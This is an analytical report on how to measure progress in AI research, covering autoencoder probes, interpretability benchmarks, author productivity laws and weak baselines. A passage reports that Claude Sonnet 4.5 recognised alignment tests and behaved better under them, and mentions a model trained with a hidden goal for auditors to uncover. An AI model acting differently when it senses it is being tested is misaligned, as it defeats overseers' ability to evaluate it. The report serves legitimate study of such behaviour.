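In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a test of autoencoders on a task that matters outside the field, detecting harmful requests to a chatbot. They reasoned that an autoencoder's features should correspond to real concepts. A probe that used only a few of them would then be less likely to fit accidents of the training data, and should work better on unfamiliar requests than an ordinary probe on the raw signals.

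The researchers trained probes for harmful intent on 4,046 requests and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, some wrapped in jailbreaks unseen in training. The ordinary probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar requests. A probe on a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples. With about 20 features it fitted them and did well on similar requests, but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Further training of the autoencoder on chat data closed about half the gap. An ordinary probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the signals also did worse, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded information about harmful intent.

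The autoencoder did help the team find and remove formatting differences between the harmful and harmless examples. That clean-up also helped the ordinary probe, so the comparison was slightly unfair to the autoencoder. Even so, the team cut back its basic research on autoencoders and suggested that the field had over-invested in them.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from a wider study of probes. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, members of that group, who had wanted autoencoders to outperform other methods, say that promising results repeatedly disappeared once they looked hard for a strong simple method to compare against.

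Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, disputed what the DeepMind experiment had tested. He argued that even a perfect autoencoder might not yield probes that generalise better, because the idea that classifiers do better with a few clean concepts is a separate hypothesis. He also thought some of the negative results had wider implications than DeepMind had acknowledged. In his view, if a probe that sorts requests into harmful and harmless without explaining the model beats a tool that does explain it, people need interpretability of any kind less than they thought.

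Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, replied that no single experiment had changed his mind. He cited failures on several practical tasks and the autoencoders' known flaws, and said that if they were a great advance, good uses for them should not have been so hard to find.

### Benchmarks for the autoencoders themselves

Until 2025, developers of autoencoders mostly competed on how closely a design could rebuild the model's signals with a given number of active features. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) use an extreme case in *SAEBench* to show the weakness of this measure. An infinitely large dictionary, with an entry for every possible list of signals, could rebuild everything perfectly with one active feature without explaining anything about the model.

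Their benchmark instead scores autoencoders on eight metrics, including whether a language model can describe what a feature responds to and whether different concepts have separate features. They applied it to more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs. The Matryoshka design did slightly worse than others on the old trade-off but best on five of the eight metrics. If the new metrics are right, developers who relied on the old one would have passed over a better design.

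Chanin (2026), who helped build SAEBench, checked the new metrics in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and found that two of SAEBench's fail basic tests. Both involve removing features. One measures how much this reduces a classifier's reliance on an unwanted cue, such as gender when guessing a person's profession. The other measures whether removing the features for one profession leaves the classifiers for other professions intact.

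When Chanin removed 500 features at a time, scores on both metrics fell as the autoencoder trained for longer, as though training made it worse. He also built an artificial model whose true features he knew, and used them to make a perfect autoencoder. On the unwanted-cue metric, it scored below 11 of the 35 autoencoders that learned the features from data. Two of Matryoshka's five wins were on these metrics, so the case for that design now rests on the other three.

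The other metrics were better but noisy. Chanin trained four variants of one design three times each and compared them on 34 scores, counting each setting of a metric separately. Only seven scores reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those measured how well the autoencoder rebuilt the signals. On several others, a different variant scored best in each round of training.

He also checked whether different metrics ranked autoencoders in the same order. The average rank correlation between metrics was 0.44 for very different designs and 0.08, almost no agreement, for similar ones. Much of the literature consists of papers that make a small change to a design and claim a better score. If the scores can't reliably distinguish such similar designs, we can't use them to tell which of those papers were advances.

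Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) took the idea and title of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* from the 2018 saliency tests. They held parts of an autoencoder at or near random values, trained the rest, and compared the result with a fully trained one.

| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the model's signals | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability, scored by a language model | 0.90 | 0.87 |
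| Detecting concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

In the loosest version of these autoencoders, training could change the random patterns, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. A pattern at that limit can still have a learned component 60 per cent as long as the whole pattern, because √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6. That leaves room for substantial learning, and this version matched the fully trained autoencoders on interpretability. The table is therefore stronger evidence against the measures than against autoencoders.

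Their other experiment is harder to dismiss. They generated artificial signals from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare, and trained four autoencoder designs on them. All four accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the signals, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, almost all of them common, and the fourth recovered 43 per cent. An autoencoder can therefore account for most of the variation while missing most of the features it should find.

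### Better news from circuits

The strongest evidence of measurable progress comes from work on circuits. In *MIB*, a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) compared methods for finding them. They kept a proposed circuit intact, replaced the signals in the rest of the model with those from a different input, and measured how much the model's behaviour changed. They repeated this at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the connections to all of them, and combined the differences into one score, where 0 is best.

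Two of their tasks were already widely used: the sentence about Mary and John, and sums with numbers of up to two digits. They added multiple-choice questions, which researchers had hardly studied, to see whether methods worked on anything new. The table gives results for Llama-3.1 8B, the largest model they used. Attribution patching quickly estimates how much each connection matters, and the refined version repeats the estimate in several steps.

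| Task | Random circuit | Attribution patching | Refined version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Sums | 0.75 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Questions about the colour of objects | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Easier school science questions | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Harder school science questions | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.22 |

Both methods do far better than chance on every task, so they are finding something real. The refinement brought some large gains, such as cutting the gap from 0.15 to 0.02 on the Mary and John sentences in a smaller model, Qwen-2.5. But on the unfamiliar tasks in the table, it matched the older method once and did worse twice. Researchers may have improved their methods on the examples they knew best.

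The benchmark's second part tested whether methods could locate a single concept, such as which of four answers is correct. A method passed a trial if changing the signals it selected changed the model's answer in the predicted way. On the easier science questions in Llama, a method that learned from labelled examples succeeded 88 per cent of the time on average across layers, compared with 85 per cent for selecting ordinary neurons and 74 per cent for selecting autoencoder features. Mueller and colleagues conclude that autoencoder features are no better than neurons, but that the clear differences between methods make them more confident that the field has made real progress.

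### A problem found before release

Some researchers would judge interpretability by whether it has ever caught something that other tests missed, rather than by benchmarks. The best-documented case concerns Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025. According to Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published that December, Anthropic's usual alignment tests put the model's rate of misaligned behaviour at 0 per cent. The model was behaving well because it had become much better at recognising tests.

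Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the model's signals that corresponded to awareness of being in a test, and subtracted it. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. DeepMind's team notes that changing a model's signals can have side effects, so researchers in such experiments have to show that the new behaviour comes from the loss of test awareness and not from the interference itself. The subtraction also removed only part of the awareness. Even so, a test had stopped working, and people who knew how to work with a model's internals repaired it before release.

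The method was among the simplest in the field. The direction that worked best came from one pair of contrasting prompts, and autoencoders did not beat it. If this case is typical, the papers behind practical successes may be a small share of the count, and much of the growth went into autoencoders, which were not needed here.

In a more artificial exercise, researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked colleagues who did not know the goal to find it. Marks, who took part in that work, later reported that a simple search of the training data by meaning also worked well, which made the exercise weaker evidence for interpretability.

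### Three verdicts on the field

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) give the harshest verdict in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They argue that years of effort have failed to provide insight into how AI systems behave, and blame a flawed founding assumption. The evidence on autoencoders fits their view fairly well, but the circuit results and the Sonnet 4.5 audit show that "failed" is too strong. The audit, however, needed very little understanding of the model.

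Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, took the opposite view in an essay a month earlier. He hopes for something like an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. Models now predict patterns in DNA and proteins that people cannot easily understand, and recent papers also persuaded him that interpretability can help extract biological insight from them. Neither AxBench nor SAEBench measures that kind of success. His main forecast is not due until 2030 at the earliest, so a disappointing benchmark in 2026 does not contradict it.

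According to Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in July 2025, Nanda's group now hopes to identify 90 per cent of the concepts a model uses 90 per cent of the time, with other safety methods filling the gaps. By December, Google DeepMind had said it was moving away from complete reverse-engineering because it was disappointed with the progress made by its own team and others. The group spent much of 2024 on autoencoders and now thinks it learned little in the first six months, because it tracked how well they rebuilt signals without knowing how much a better score mattered.

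It now asks each project to choose a proxy task, an objective test on today's models that stands in for a real goal. Examples include suppressing test awareness in Sonnet 4.5 and extracting a hidden goal. In a talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) urged other researchers to do the same.

A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects that researchers can almost never say in advance how the most important discoveries will be useful. Newton, for example, could not have forecast the uses of mechanics before inventing it, and a demand for results within ten years might have discouraged him. DeepMind's group answers that research with frequent feedback moves faster even towards distant goals, and that curiosity-driven work is fine if researchers limit the time they spend on it and then test what they found.

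Marks offers a way to narrow the disagreement. He doubts that complete, exact explanations are much more useful than rough ones, so if interpretability is ever going to be useful, rough explanations should be useful already. If he is right, the field's record so far is strong evidence of whether it will ever be useful. Someone who expects interpretability to become useful only when it can explain a model almost completely can give that record almost no weight.

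### Why the count settles nothing here

The test of paper counts described earlier needs a series of scores over time, which interpretability lacks. AxBench, SAEBench and MIB all appeared between January and April 2025, after conferences had been publishing interpretability papers for years.

An analyst could measure past progress by running old methods on new benchmarks, as Mueller and colleagues did with attribution patching. But the choice of benchmark would largely determine the result. Scores for reconstructing a model's internal activations would suggest steady improvement. On AxBench, sparse autoencoders, a popular tool, would perform far worse than simply prompting the model. On MIB, methods would perform well but show little recent gain on unfamiliar tasks.

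Interpretability has no agreed measure of success, so forecasters can't settle disagreements about its progress. One might take the 657 papers as a sign that researchers will soon understand models, while another might see the growing count as hype and think the papers have achieved almost nothing. Both can cite a respectable measure, and neither can prove the other wrong. The robustness figure of 1.1 points per thousand papers was crude, but critics could challenge it with better numbers because everyone was looking at the same score.

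DeepMind's proxy tasks would let researchers tell when an individual project has failed, which is a clear improvement, but they are less useful for forecasting. The group advises researchers to replace a proxy task once it stops tracking the real goal, because people who optimise for a fixed test learn its quirks. Its example is a lie detector that catches only models that openly write down their intention to lie. If researchers follow that advice, the scores from 2026 and 2030 will come from different tests and cannot be plotted as a single trend.

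## How few authors write most papers, and who makes the advances

A paper count gives a student's only paper the same weight as a leading laboratory's fiftieth. How much this distorts the measurement of progress depends on how unevenly papers are spread among authors, and on whether the people who write the most papers also make most of the advances.

### Lotka's law

In *The frequency distribution of scientific productivity*, the statistician Alfred Lotka (1926) measured how unevenly scientists publish. He counted the entries for each chemist whose surname began with A or B in an index of chemistry papers from 1907 to 1916. Of the 6,891 chemists, 57.9 per cent had one entry, 15.4 per cent had two and 7.2 per cent had three. He found almost the same pattern in a reference book that listed only outstanding contributions to physics up to 1900, where 59.2 per cent of the 1,325 physicists appeared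 once.

Lotka's law is the rule he drew from this: the number of authors with n papers is about 1/n² of the number with one. As a share of all authors,

f(n) = C/n²

The shares must add up to 1. Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6, C is 6/π², or 0.608, so about 61 per cent of authors write a single paper. The exponent 2 is approximate, as Lotka's best fits were 1.89 for chemistry and 2.02 for physics. Modern definitions, such as Black's (2004) in *Lotka's law*, do not fix the exponent.

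For a field of 10,000 authors, if each paper counts for one person only, the law gives these figures:

| Papers per author | Authors | Papers they wrote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,079 | 6,079 |
| 2 | 1,520 | 3,040 |
| 3 | 675 | 2,026 |
| 4 to 6 | 792 | 3,749 |
| 7 to 78 | 856 | 15,139 |

The table stops at 78 papers because the formula gives fewer than one author for each higher count. Together, those higher counts would add 78 authors, so the table somewhat understates the concentration. The 856 authors with seven or more papers wrote just over half of the total.

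Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, proposed a much smaller core. He held that half the papers in a field come from a group whose size is the square root of the total number of authors, as Rousseau (2002) explains in *Price and Rousseau*, a message to a mailing list for bibliometricians. In a field of 10,000 authors, 100 would write half the papers. Rousseau calls the rule too simple and cites papers against it, including one that Price co-wrote.

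Lotka's law and Price's law disagree because under Lotka's law the core, the authors who write half the papers, grows faster than the square root of the number of authors. If there are N authors, those with up to m papers each write CN × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m) papers in total, and that sum grows roughly as the logarithm of m. Half the papers therefore come from authors with more papers than about the square root of the highest individual output. The highest output is about √(CN), so this threshold grows as N^(1/4). The number of authors above it is roughly CN divided by the threshold, which grows as N^(3/4). A field with 100 times as many authors would have a core about 32 times as large under Lotka's law and 10 times as large under Price's.

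Price's figure of 100 follows from Lotka's formula if the list of authors extends to the point where the formula predicts only one more, but that author would have written about 6,000 papers. Real lists run out of authors at much lower paper counts. Among Lotka's chemists, the formula predicts 64 people with more than 65 papers each, but he found 12.

The calculation above predicts that about 170 of the 1,325 physicists in Lotka's data made half of the listed contributions. Adding up his table gives 179. The 36 physicists in Price's core made only 22 per cent of the contributions.

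### Authors of AI papers

*Testing Lotka's Law and Pattern of Author Productivity in the Scholarly Publications* (Ahmad, Batcha and Jahina, 2019) tests Lotka's law on 9,734 papers from 2008 to 2017, found by searching Web of Science for "artificial intelligence". Lotka credited a joint paper only to its senior author, but this study gives every co-author a full credit. The "31,803 scientists" it reports are therefore authorship credits, and its table of output covers 23,460 people.

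Of those people, 81 per cent had one paper. The best-fitting exponent was 2.84, with C at 0.81. They measured fit by the largest gap between the observed and predicted cumulative shares, and rejected any fit with a gap above 0.0185. The gap was 0.007 with an exponent of 2.84 and 0.20 with an exponent of 2. Their test therefore rejects Lotka's inverse-square version by a wide margin, although they write that it holds. *Lotka's frequency distribution of scientific productivity* (Coile, 1977) was already correcting similar misapplications of the law.

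Price's rule fits these data even less well. Under the rule, the 153 most prolific authors, the square root of all 23,460, would hold half of the credits, but they hold about 5 per cent. It takes about a third of all the authors to reach half.

The split is different in much larger collections. Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (*D3*, 2022) assembled records of about 6 million computer science publications by 2.9 million authors and compared them with the ACL Anthology, a library of papers on language processing.

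| Collection | Authors with exactly one paper |
|---|---|
| Lotka's law, exponent 2 | 61% |
| Lotka's chemists, 1907–1916 | 58% |
| All computer science | 46% |
| Language processing | 58% |
| Papers found by searching for "artificial intelligence" | 81% |

Part of this spread comes from how the analysts defined each field. Someone who wrote twenty papers on neural networks, only one of which used the words "artificial intelligence", counts as a one-paper author in the last row and a prolific one in the row for all computer science. Older estimates also depend on which papers are included. Ahmad and colleagues mention two 1979 studies of computer science. One put the exponent at 3, and the other argued that 2 holds if the data come from a large enough set of journals.

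Newcomers account for some of the rest. Wahle and colleagues suspect that language processing has more one-paper authors than computer science as a whole because so many people have recently joined it. A surge of newcomers raises the share of one-paper authors for a while, even if all of them go on to long careers. By that reasoning, a narrow, fast-growing subfield such as deepfake detection should be near the top of the range. Most interpretability papers are so recent that many of their authors have hardly had time to write a second one.

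This also affects the studies of research productivity that measured effort by the number of different people who published on a topic. If half or more of those people published only once, doubling the number of authors may add much less than double the work.

### Who sets the records

One-paper authors would not be a problem for forecasters if they made advances as often as other authors. Martínez-Plumed, Barredo and colleagues (2021), in *Research community dynamics behind popular AI benchmarks*, studied who improves record scores on 25 popular benchmarks, using around 2,000 results. They grouped the researchers and institutions behind the results into communities, based on links that go beyond joint authorship. Communities that mixed universities with companies, spanned several institutions or kept working on a benchmark were more likely to improve the record. The European Commission's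 summary, *AI research* (2021), adds that communities that included a company such as Google, Microsoft or Facebook were also more likely to do so.

Persistent communities may have an advantage partly because they submit more results, and each submission is another chance at the record. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues also warn against extending their findings beyond the benchmarks they chose. Popular benchmarks do have a lot of influence, though. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, a study of dataset use between 2015 and 2020, found that machine learning research was concentrating on fewer and fewer datasets.

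*The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (Liang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) finds that all-academic teams publish most AI papers, but companies now produce far more of the notable models. In its set of 173 notable language and vision models, 25 of those from 2022 came from companies and 2 from academic teams. Around 2012, academics still made most of the record-setting models. The selection criteria favour companies, because a model needed at least 1,000 citations and use in large projects, and companies are better placed to deploy what they build, but this bias would have to be very strong to produce a split of 25 to 2.

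The split between academia and industry is more even among ordinary papers than among landmark models. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (2023) covers a sample of 100 papers on language processing, which contained 73 claims of a record score, some of them on a restricted version of a benchmark. Academics and companies made nearly the same number of claims, though they differed in how much they improved the score. Counting record claims therefore gives a quite different view of who is advancing the field than counting landmark models does.

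Leadership on a single benchmark can also change quickly. SWE-bench, which academics created, tests whether programs can fix real software bugs. According to *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025), the benchmark's creators submitted the first entries, and other organisations joined from May and June 2024. By 2025, the median academic entry scored notably lower than the median company entry.

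Adversarial robustness has a small core of authors too. Carlini, who kept the list of the subfield's papers, co-wrote both large re-evaluations of its defences.

### New ideas in a crowded field

Extra papers might slow progress as well as adding little to it. Chu and Evans (2021) argue in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* that this can happen for two reasons. Readers and reviewers who cannot keep up judge new work by how it relates to famous papers, which pushes authors to stay close to those papers. New ideas also compete for attention. Chu and Evans compare this to dropping sand on a pile. Grains dropped slowly can each set off a large avalanche, but when they fall quickly, the small slides interfere with one another and none moves the whole pile.

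They tested the idea on 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects, including AI, which is one of the ten largest. Their estimates for fields of different sizes are below.

| Papers published in the field that year | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share that disrupt earlier work | 49% | 27% | 13% |
| Share ranking in the most disruptive 5 per cent | 8.8% | 3.6% | 0.6% |

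A paper counts as disruptive if the later papers that cite it tend not to cite the works it cited, as though it had replaced them. As a field grows, its list of the 50 most-cited papers changes less from year to year. The rank correlation between one year's list and the next rises from 0.25 when the field publishes 1,000 papers a year to 0.74 at 100,000. In electrical engineering, the less-cited half of the papers received 43.7 per cent of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, but only a little over 20 per cent at 100,000.

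Larger fields in the table have a smaller share of highly disruptive papers but still produce more of them. A field with 1,000 papers has 88 in the most disruptive group, and a field with 100,000 has about 600, so a hundredfold rise in papers goes with only a roughly sevenfold rise in highly disruptive ones. Disruption scores may also change for reasons unrelated to ideas. Wahle and colleagues found that recent computer science papers have longer reference lists than older ones. The more works a paper cites, the more likely it is that a later paper will cite one of them too, which lowers the first paper's disruption score.

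Chu and Evans acknowledge that they cannot rule out other causes. In the *Supplementary Information* to their paper, they consider that a young field may try many directions until it finds a fruitful set of founding papers, which then attracts the researchers who make it large. In that case, the settled list would cause the growth. Field size still had a significant effect after they controlled for the passage of time.

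A post about the paper on the blog Infoproc (2021) suggests that breakthroughs a small laboratory can easily check, such as deep learning, are an exception and can spread quickly even in a crowded field. If so, a trusted benchmark helps protect a subfield from the effects of crowding, and interpretability is the most exposed of the three because its researchers cannot agree on how to score explanations.

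### What occasional authors contribute

The argument against counting papers is strongest when the growth comes from people outside the small core of regular authors. The blog Nintil cites a 2014 study by Ioannidis and colleagues, who found that 15 million scientists published something between 1996 and 2011 and that 1 per cent of them published every year. That 1 per cent accounted for 40 per cent of all papers and 87 per cent of those with more than 1,000 citations.

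On these figures, a paper from outside the group was about a tenth as likely to pass 1,000 citations as a paper from inside it. If the outsiders doubled their output and the group's stayed the same, the number of papers would rise by 60 per cent and the number of highly cited ones by 13 per cent. The real gap is probably smaller, because senior scientists' names often go on papers that students wrote, so the group gets credit for the students' work. Citations also measure attention, which famous names attract.

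The philosopher José Ortega y Gasset wrote that experimental science had advanced largely through "men astoundingly mediocre, and even less than mediocre", whose small results prepare the way for great ones. Sociologists call this the Ortega hypothesis. The Spectator reported in 1972 that Jonathan and Stephen Cole had refuted it in the journal *Science* by showing that only a minority of scientists contribute to progress at all.

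"Demolished" is too strong, since the Coles relied on citations. A minor paper may help a leading group without being cited, by ruling out a dead end or teaching a student how to run an experiment. For example, failed defences against adversarial examples led to better tests.

Lotka took his physicists from a reference book that listed only outstanding work. The 784 people who appear in it once made 23 per cent of the contributions, so an analyst who ignored them would miss that share of the advances.

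The most prolific authors are also not necessarily the most important. Küll (2022), in *Analyzing the State of Computer Science Research with the DBLP Discovery Dataset*, found that the most-cited authors in computer science concentrate on computer vision and pattern recognition, while the most productive prefer engineering topics. Publishing habits differ between topics, so a list of the most productive authors partly reflects which topics have papers that are quick to write.

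Another defence of the wide base is that it supplies new ideas. Liang and colleagues scored papers on how unusual their combinations of references were. In 2020, the median score for academic teams was 2.8 times that for company teams, while company papers attracted more citations. Not all academics are newcomers, and an unusual combination of references may lead nowhere. But ImageNet's data and some early methods for training deep networks came from universities, and companies later built their records on them.

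If that pattern is typical, growth in papers could precede progress by several years, and an analyst who tests only a one-year delay would miss the connection. If the Coles are right, testing longer delays won't reveal one either.

### Work that companies do not publish

The errors described so far make publication counts overstate progress. Company research has the opposite effect, because an advance that nobody writes up as a paper isn't counted. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) observe in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* that companies now establish what their models can do mainly in press releases and blog posts, where they choose which benchmarks to highlight. These announcements largely define the state of the art for researchers as well as for the public.

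The available lists of company research are hard to compare. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* counts 59 posts on OpenAI's blog from 2016 to 2025, 86 on Anthropic's from 2021 to 2025, and 233 papers in Google DeepMind's index, which starts only in 2023. DeepMind's index includes papers that the other two companies would not feature on their front pages. Second-hand reports suggest that safety researchers at DeepMind find it harder than others to get resources or permission to publish.

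*Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023) partly avoids the limits of publication counts by also comparing companies on citations, the size of their training runs and their contributions to new algorithms. OpenAI ranked among the leaders, with Google and Meta. A forecaster who went by its 59 blog posts in ten years would have ranked it much lower.

Unpublished company work and the surplus of papers by occasional authors won't reliably cancel out, because both can change from year to year. If a company stops publishing its safety research, the count falls even if the work speeds up. Outsiders can learn about some of this unpublished work by testing finished products. That is how they found that the best commercial detectors of fake images beat most published ones. But they can only test what a company has released, so this evidence always arrives late.

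## Duplicate papers, weak comparisons and papers written with AI

Paper counts can track progress only if papers reflect distinct attempts on a problem, but many papers overlap. Some of that overlap is useful. Two groups may reach the same result without knowing of each other. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1961 that this is the normal pattern in science, and that someone else would soon have made most of the discoveries we credit to one person. A group may also repeat a published experiment to check whether the result holds. Readers then learn whether to rely on the published method, even though the replication doesn't propose a new one.

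Other overlap adds little, as when a group changes one part of a known method and publishes it under a new name. A group may also propose a new method that beats older ones only because nobody tuned the older ones as carefully.

Even a careful reader would struggle to sort these papers into categories such as replications and new work. *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems* (2026) surveys 51 papers from a conference track reserved for replications. These papers often rebuild the original models and then add new algorithms, measures or experiments.

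### What a repeated attempt adds

If each group working on a problem has a 0.3 chance of solving it, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n groups succeeds is 1 − 0.7ⁿ.

| Groups | Chance that at least one succeeds | Expected number of successful groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 3.0 |

Going from five groups to ten on the same problem doubles the expected number of papers that announce a solution, but it raises the chance that the problem is solved only from 0.83 to 0.97. If the extra five groups had worked on a different problem of equal difficulty, the expected number of papers would be the same, but the expected number of solved problems would be 1.66 instead of 0.97.

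Extra attempts help more on hard problems. If each group has a 0.02 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.10 with five groups and 0.18 with ten, so the last five nearly double it. Extra attempts can also bring a solution sooner. If each group has a 0.3 chance and tries again every year, a solution takes 3.3 years on average with one group and 1.2 with five. Ten groups save only about two more months.

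Repeat studies also help when a published result may be wrong. Suppose half of all claimed improvements are real, and a replication confirms 90 per cent of the real ones and 10 per cent of the false ones. A confirmed claim is then 90 per cent likely to be real, up from 50 per cent.

All of this assumes that attempts are independent, but groups that share data, training and favourite ideas tend to fail together. If an approach cannot work, having more groups try it will not help. Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026) give an example using AI instead of research groups. In *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, they had Claude Opus 5 write prediction programs for scientific tasks, and scored each program on a scale where 0 is a trivial guess and 1 is the published deep-learning method. On nine tasks, single attempts averaged 0.88, and choosing the best of five raised the average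 only to 0.90.

Repeated attempts at one task usually scored about the same. The choice among them also relied on the model's own estimate of its score, which was only roughly right, so a better way of choosing might have raised the score more. Still, if many researchers use the same few models to run their experiments, their papers may become less independent than they appear from their separate author lists.

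### Thirty-seven versions of one method

Near-identical variants of a method can accumulate for decades. Suppose a bank has records of 10,000 payments, 50 of them fraudulent. A program trained on these records can be right 99.5 per cent of the time by never predicting fraud. SMOTE, a method introduced in 2002, addresses this by adding artificial frauds to the training data, each a random point on the line between two similar real frauds. More than 34,000 works now cite the paper that introduced it.

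*SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) examines 37 methods that generate artificial examples in this way. It finds that their designers kept revising the same six choices: which real examples to start from, how many artificial ones to make from each, which neighbour to pair it with, where to place the new point, what to discard afterwards, and at what stage of training to generate the examples. Twenty-four methods change the choice of starting examples, and 22 change the pairing.

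In their own papers, the new methods beat SMOTE in 79 per cent of the comparisons that had a winner. Intharah and colleagues then compared ten alternatives with SMOTE under the same rules, using two strong learning programs. Only one variant ranked cases more accurately than SMOTE, and only on one measure after extra tuning. SMOTE itself often did no better than leaving the data unchanged. Lowering the score at which the program calls a payment fraudulent is simpler, and it balanced missed frauds against false alarms better than SMOTE did.

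Researchers could have discovered this much earlier, but they seldom checked. Only one of the 71 experimental studies in the audit compared its method with the simple remedy of giving rare cases more weight. About half of the 71 chose their settings on the same data they used for the final test.

The audit covers papers chosen for their influence, while the wider search found 3,097 relevant records. It therefore tests only the better-known variants, and only on data in tables. The new methods won more often on data whose rare cases lie close to common ones. Some of them were designed for such data, so a few may be real advances for that purpose.

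### Gains over badly tuned rivals

Readers can recognize a variant by its resemblance to an earlier method. A new method whose advantage comes from an unfair comparison is harder to spot, because someone has to retest the older method properly.

Suppose ten papers in a row each report a 10 per cent gain. If each built on the last, a score of 0.20 would reach 0.52. If each author instead starts from a system that scores 0.20, all ten papers report 0.22, and the field has made no progress since the first.

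In the 2009 workshop paper *Relative Significance is Insufficient*, Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues found this pattern in research on document search. They collected the scores from 108 conference papers published between 1998 and 2008. Many of the papers claimed significant improvements, but scores on the standard tests showed no upward trend. On one of those tests, a free search program called Terrier beat all but four of the results published after its release in 2005.

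Armstrong and colleagues compiled published scores without re-running any systems. Scores kept improving on a newer web-search task, so the stagnation did not extend to the whole field.

Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, went further and tried to re-run the methods. They could reproduce, with reasonable effort, seven of 18 deep-learning methods from leading conferences for recommending items such as products and films. Simple methods, once tuned, often beat six of the seven, and the seventh did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear model.

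In one test, the new method put an item the user wanted among its top five suggestions 42 per cent of the time. Suggesting the five most popular items to everybody, a comparison the original paper did not include, succeeded 54 per cent of the time. *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*, a longer follow-up by Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues (2019), reported that simple methods could beat 11 of 12 reproducible deep-learning methods.

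The problem persisted despite the publicity. Shehzad, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach (2025), in *A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models*, examined a newer family of recommenders that try to infer what a user wants to do. They could run the code for 5 of 13 papers, almost the same share as in 2019, and each of the five performed worse than at least one traditional method. In the data shared for one of them, the test set overlapped with the training set for 17,290 of 23,566 users.

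The most detailed re-test covers metric learning, which trains a program to place pictures of the same thing close together so that people can search by picture. Papers had claimed to more than double the accuracy of a method from 2006. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (2020), Musgrave, Belongie and Lim gave every method the same network and image processing, and tuned each without using the test data. The table gives the share of pictures whose nearest match was correct.

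| Pictures | Before metric learning | 2006 method | Best later method (2016–2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 51.1% | 68.1% | 67.7% |
| Cars | 46.9% | 81.8% | 85.5% |
| Products | 50.7% | 73.1% | 76.2% |

The 2006 method was the best on birds. On cars and products, later methods gained three to four points, a real improvement but far from a doubling. Musgrave and colleagues traced some of the old method's poor published scores to a 2016 paper that had used a tiny fraction of the available picture pairs. Later researchers copied those scores instead of running the method themselves. Another group re-tested the same methods at about the same time and addressed many of the same flaws, a small example of the simultaneous discovery Merton described.

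### Recent checks

Ritzert (2026), in *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, used language models to extract 27,723 results from 885 papers on learning from networks of linked items. In 67.1 per cent of them, at least one method scored significantly worse than an earlier paper had reported for the same method.

The problem may be smaller than that figure suggests. The average paper contributed about 31 results, so if errors fell at random, faults in only 3.5 per cent of results would affect two thirds of papers. Ritzert also made many comparisons without correcting for their number, so some of the gaps will be due to chance. The size of the gaps is stronger evidence. In 38.5 per cent of cases, using the best published score would have closed at least half the distance between the method and the record.

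Ellington and colleagues tested papers from more prestigious journals, drawing 36 tasks from studies that introduced deep-learning methods in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related titles. The AI model's programs matched or beat the published method on 12 tasks, and on the median task they recovered 95.5 per cent of the published method's advantage over a trivial guess. The test somewhat favoured the simple approach, because some of the programs were small neural networks and the model had access to the published score for most tasks. On six tasks the programs recovered less than half of the advantage, so the published methods there achieved something that a quick attempt could not.

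Results for language models are mixed. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reports a re-run of five methods for making models state fewer falsehoods. Three showed roughly the published pattern, but none fully reproduced its original results. One of the three improved accuracy, but the re-run did not support its developers' claim that it did so without making models less helpful.

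Researchers tend to audit fields they already suspect, so these failure rates do not apply to machine learning as a whole. But most defences against adversarial examples also failed when audited, and some interpretability tools did worse than plain prompting, which suggests that the problem is common.

### Are there more papers because there are more authors?

If papers overlap this much, it matters who is writing the additional ones. The same people may be dividing their work into smaller pieces, or more people may have joined. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Behind the Paper Explosion*, separate the two with an identity:

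papers = number of authors × average papers per author

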